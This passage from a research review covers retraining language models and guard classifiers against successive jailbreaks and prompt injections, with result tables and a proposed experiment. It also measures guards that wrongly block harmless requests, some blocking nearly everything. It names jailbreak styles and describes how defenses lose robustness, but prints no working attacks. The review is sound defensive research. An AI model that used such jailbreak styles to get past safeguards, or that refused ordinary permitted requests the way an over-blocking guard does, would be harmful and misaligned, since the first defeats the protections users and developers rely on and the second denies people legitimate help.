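10. **Run one test yourself if the weights are available.** Use AutoAttack for ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations, and add an attack designed for the whole system if the defense includes anything besides a single classifier. For spatial or color changes, rerun the original attack against the updated weights.

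## Language models trained on successive jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model break its own rules, usually by disguising a request that the model would normally refuse. Developers can train the model itself to refuse a new jailbreak, or they can train a guard, a separate and usually much smaller classifier that blocks harmful prompts. Either one may lose some of its earlier protection over many rounds of updates. The few studies that have checked for this found a large loss in one training run, and almost none where developers retrained on every attack collected so far.

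*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes how ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the new data are harmless. This section covers what happens when the new training is itself a defense.

### What changes when the attack is text

Unlike an image attack, a jailbreak has no fixed limit on how much it can change the input, and it can run from one sentence to several pages. It only has to keep the harmful intent of the original request, and a person or another model judges whether it does. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the jailbreak gets the model to comply.

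That rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of eight will succeed 34% of the time. A developer comparing two versions of a model therefore has to allow the same number of attempts against each, much like fixing the number of search steps in an image attack. The judge has to stay the same too, because the newer version would look weaker if a stricter judge scored it.

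Types of jailbreak overlap more than attacks such as StAdv and ℓ2 perturbations do, because many of them present a familiar harmful request in a new form. Training on one type can therefore protect against others, which makes it harder to tell which round of training made the model robust to a given type.

A developer can also update a guard without changing the model behind it, so the update can't damage the model's general abilities. Some systems don't change any weights. For example, *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) adds defense rules to an external memory after each jailbreak attempt. New training can't overwrite these rules, although an attacker may still find a wording they don't cover.

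### A sequence of prompt injections

The clearest loss appears with prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in text the model has to process. Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on nine kinds of prompt injection, one after another. They froze the original weights and trained LoRA adapters, replaying examples from a buffer of 60. They tested the model again on the earlier kinds and calculated backward transfer, which is negative when later training worsens performance on earlier kinds.

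The table compares three versions of the method. The last column shows the share of attacks the model resisted, averaged over all rounds and all attacks seen up to each round.

| Version | Attack success rate | Backward transfer, points | Average resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, replaying weak spots more often | 3.5% | +2.8 | 85.0% |
| GRPO, replaying at random | 16.3% | +0.3 | 60.0% |
| DPO | 33.5% | −23.1 | 62.6% |

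DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on stored pairs of responses, one safe and one unsafe, and makes the safe one more likely relative to the other. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model write several new responses to each prompt. A judge marks each response as safe or unsafe, and training makes the safe ones more likely. The model trained with DPO lost an average of 23.1 points across the eight earlier attacks. Sood and colleagues write that DPO overwrote earlier defenses faster than replay could restore them.

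A likely reason is that GRPO trains on responses sampled from the current model, while DPO trains on stored responses that may no longer resemble the model's output. This is similar to the problem with stored adversarial images, but the experiment doesn't isolate it as the cause.

The first version selects replay examples by their margin, which is the log probability of the safe response minus that of the unsafe one. Examples with lower margins get more replay. At a temperature of 1, three examples with margins of 3, 1 and −1 would receive about 2%, 12% and 87% of the replay. Sood and colleagues recompute the margins at the start of each round, so an attack gets more replay when the model begins to lose its robustness to it.

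Random replay had almost no net forgetting but a much lower average. The model may have resisted attacks less well throughout, or, as Sood and colleagues interpret the result, it may have lost protection midway and regained it. The full accuracy matrix would show which happened. They also don't report the number of test prompts or the spread across runs, so a 2.5-point difference in backward transfer may be noise, though the 23-point loss is much less likely to be.

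The only test of harmless use was question answering. The defended model scored 31.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 30.0% for the undefended model. A model could score this well and still refuse many harmless requests about computer security.

### Retraining on everything collected so far

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest record of repeated testing. It describes six updates to a guard model, a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters that the security company Sangfor put into production. Three updates addressed new jailbreak techniques (classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation), and the other three addressed kinds of harmful content that the guard had not learned to block.

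The table gives F1 scores, which fall when the guard misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones. The columns are in the order of the updates.

| Version | Classical Chinese | Territorial misinformation | Physical-harm misinformation | Gambling | Role-play | Mathematical notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.68 | 21.56 | 60.96 | 52.42 | 84.13 | 57.95 |
| 1 | 96.65 | 24.62 | 71.29 | 58.05 | 86.82 | 57.40 |
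| 2 | 96.11 | 98.98 | 70.00 | 55.46 | 84.77 | 62.85 |
| 3 | 95.56 | 98.85 | 99.21 | 59.97 | 87.05 | 64.69 |
| 4 | 95.23 | 99.36 | 99.61 | 98.61 | 87.33 | 66.61 |
| 5 | 96.41 | 98.99 | 99.21 | 99.03 | 98.44 | 68.67 |
| 6 | 96.24 | 99.12 | 99.22 | 98.20 | 97.87 | 97.00 |

After the last update, mean forgetting was 0.49 points relative to the best earlier version, and no threat's score fell by more than 0.83 points. The first update also raised the score on physical-harm misinformation by more than ten points without training on that threat.

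But Ming and colleagues never fine-tune the previous version. Each round trains a new model from the same base on all the data kept so far, so every row of the table shows the result of joint training. Retraining a guard this small takes about six hours on eight GPUs. The table shows that one small classifier can learn all six threats, but it doesn't measure how much robustness to earlier threats the classifier would have lost after a quick update on the newest one.

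The test prompts come from real traffic and don't overlap with the training data, but nobody wrote them to defeat version 6. The scores show that the guard still recognizes the earlier styles. An attacker who adapts a style to the current guard might get past it more often.

Ming and colleagues deploy a new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and no more than 5 points below the version in use on any earlier threat. In two rounds, the model first scored 92.65 and 93.46 on the new threat and needed an extra training stage. No drop triggered the 5-point limit. But because the limit compares only with the version in use, the score on a threat could fall 4 points in each of five updates and end 20 points lower without triggering it. Comparing with the best earlier score would prevent this. A 5-point limit may also sometimes react to chance, since the guard's score on a separate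 set of classical-Chinese attacks, reproduced from published research, jumped from 91.66 to 97.33 between versions 2 and 3.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of SSEAT and CAD, train the language model itself in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*. An attacker model searches for prompts that get past the current defender, and the successful ones are added to a growing collection. To reduce forgetting, the researchers then train the original defender, rather than the latest version, to refuse the whole collection.

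They retested six published attacks after each of two rounds of training. The average success rate fell from 12.5% to 0.2% after the first round and to zero after the second. (The paper reports 15.0% for the original model, apparently because it divides the sum of six results by five.) The original model was vulnerable mainly to CodeAttack, which succeeded 68.5% of the time before training and never afterward. The other five attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time from the start, so training could add very little robustness against them that a later round might erase.

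A harder test would have run the first-round attacker, which wrote its own prompts, against the second defender. But the main results cover only the newest attacker against that defender, where it succeeded on 7% of 100 requests.

*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) trains a defense further on new attack methods, then retests it on the methods from its initial training. In the mode that steers the protected model, the success rates of the earlier methods went from 13.25% to 12.80% on one model, from 2.38% to 2.50% on another, and from 3.80% to 3.64% on a third. In the guard mode, they were zero before and after. These results show no sign of forgetting, but two of the three steered models and all the guards started so close to zero that a change could go undetected on small test sets.

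### Claims of retention without the right test

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) use LoRA to update a small guard model when it receives prompts unlike its training data. Their main experiments restart from the same checkpoint for each of ten attacks, so they can't measure forgetting of earlier attacks. In one further run, they updated a single guard on all ten attacks in sequence. It blocked 100% of test prompts on average, and they conclude that it retains its knowledge of earlier attacks. But they tested each attack only just after the update for that attack, so the result doesn't show whether later updates weakened the guard against it.

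*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) tests a defense for models that accept images as well as text. The defense faced FigStep, then MM-SafetyBench, then FigStep again, with 500 samples of each attack. The paper reports good protection against FigStep the second time and no catastrophic forgetting. However, the defense learns while in use and needs only a few samples, so it may have quickly relearned FigStep rather than retained its protection. Repeating the second FigStep test with learning switched off would distinguish the two.

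Self-play trains attacker and defender together instead of in separate rounds. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train one model to play both roles. Their theory guarantees safe responses to any attack if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. In practice, training may not reach that point, and if the attacker stops using an old attack, the defender may forget how to handle it. The reported safety gains, of up to 95% across 14 benchmarks, compare a model with its starting point, so they don't measure whether it gained and then lost robustness to some attacks during training.

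*FORK* (2026) addresses this danger by keeping every earlier attacker and guard, because training only against the latest opponent can reopen old weaknesses. It records how often each attacker succeeds against each guard, then chooses the mixture of attackers that succeeds most often against the best mixture of guards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old attacker succeeds 10% of the time against the old guard and 50% against the new one, while the new attacker succeeds 70% of the time against the old guard and 10% against the new one. The most harmful mixture is then 60% old attacker and 40% new, so the next guard would train more against the old attacker. *FORK* also adds a small uniform share to the mixture so that no earlier version disappears.

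### Refusals of harmless requests

A guard model that blocks every prompt would also block every earlier jailbreak, so a claim of retention needs a measure of wrongly blocked requests. Yang and colleagues updated a guard on new jailbreaks, using either LoRA or fine-tuning of all the weights, then measured F1 on ordinary prompts, 640 unsafe and 314 safe. LoRA scored between 0.848 and 0.856, while full fine-tuning scored 0.800 or 0.801 after every attack. If F1 counts unsafe prompts as the class to detect, blocking everything would score 0.803. The fully fine-tuned guard had probably learned to block nearly everything, since its updates contained only jailbreaks and no examples of prompts to allow.

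The effect of fine-tuning on refusals varies widely in other studies. *Rapid Response* (2024) reported only a modest increase in refusals after fine-tuning a guard on a few examples of new jailbreaks. *Membrane* (2026) compares fine-tuning with adding entries to a filter's memory. A fine-tuned LlamaGuard-3, a widely used guard, refused 14.4% of harmless requests on average, about three times the rate of the memory filter. Across fine-tuned versions of another guard, refusals on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, ranged from 3.2% to 38.3%, depending on how heavily the training attacks disguised their requests. A developer can also delete a bad memory entry, whereas the effect of a bad training example is hard to remove from the weights.

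The usual remedy for over-refusal is to also train on harmless requests that use the same disguise as the attacks. Ming and colleagues make about half of each new batch harmless. Their original guard blocked 66.87% of harmless role-play prompts, and the guard trained for that threat blocked 1.71%. Wang and colleagues add 20,000 ordinary conversations and XSTest itself to the training data, so XSTest is no longer an independent test. In their experiment, average accuracy on eleven general tasks barely changed (56.20% to 56.32%), but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell from 75.44% to 68.46%. None of these tasks measures how often the model refuses requests.

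### The experiment that would measure the loss

No study described here compares naive fine-tuning, replay and full retraining on the same sequence of jailbreaks. An experiment on a small guard could do so:

1. Choose at least five types of jailbreak, including one that differs strongly from the rest. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) offers dated material, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023.
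2. Update copies of one guard in four ways: on the newest type alone, on the newest type with replay, with a new LoRA module per round as in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), and by retraining from the base on everything.
3. Save every version and test it on every type. Use a fixed set of unseen prompts, and also let an attacker model write new prompts of that type against that version. Keep the attacker, the judge and the number of attempts the same.
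4. Measure how many harmless requests each version blocks, including harmless requests written in the style of each attack.
5. Save the result for each request, then compute forgetting for each type and the share of harmful requests that the guard blocks under every type.
6. Repeat with a second order of attacks and several random seeds.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop that could supply the attacks for the third step. In each round, an attacker writes new prompts against the current guard, which continues training from its previous checkpoint. The attacker keeps its old strategies as it adds new ones, so earlier attacks can return during training. This amounts to replay with regenerated attacks, so an experiment built on the loop would still need a copy of the guard trained only on the newest strategies. Otherwise, low forgetting might only mean that the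 attack types overlap so much that any update would have preserved the earlier protection.
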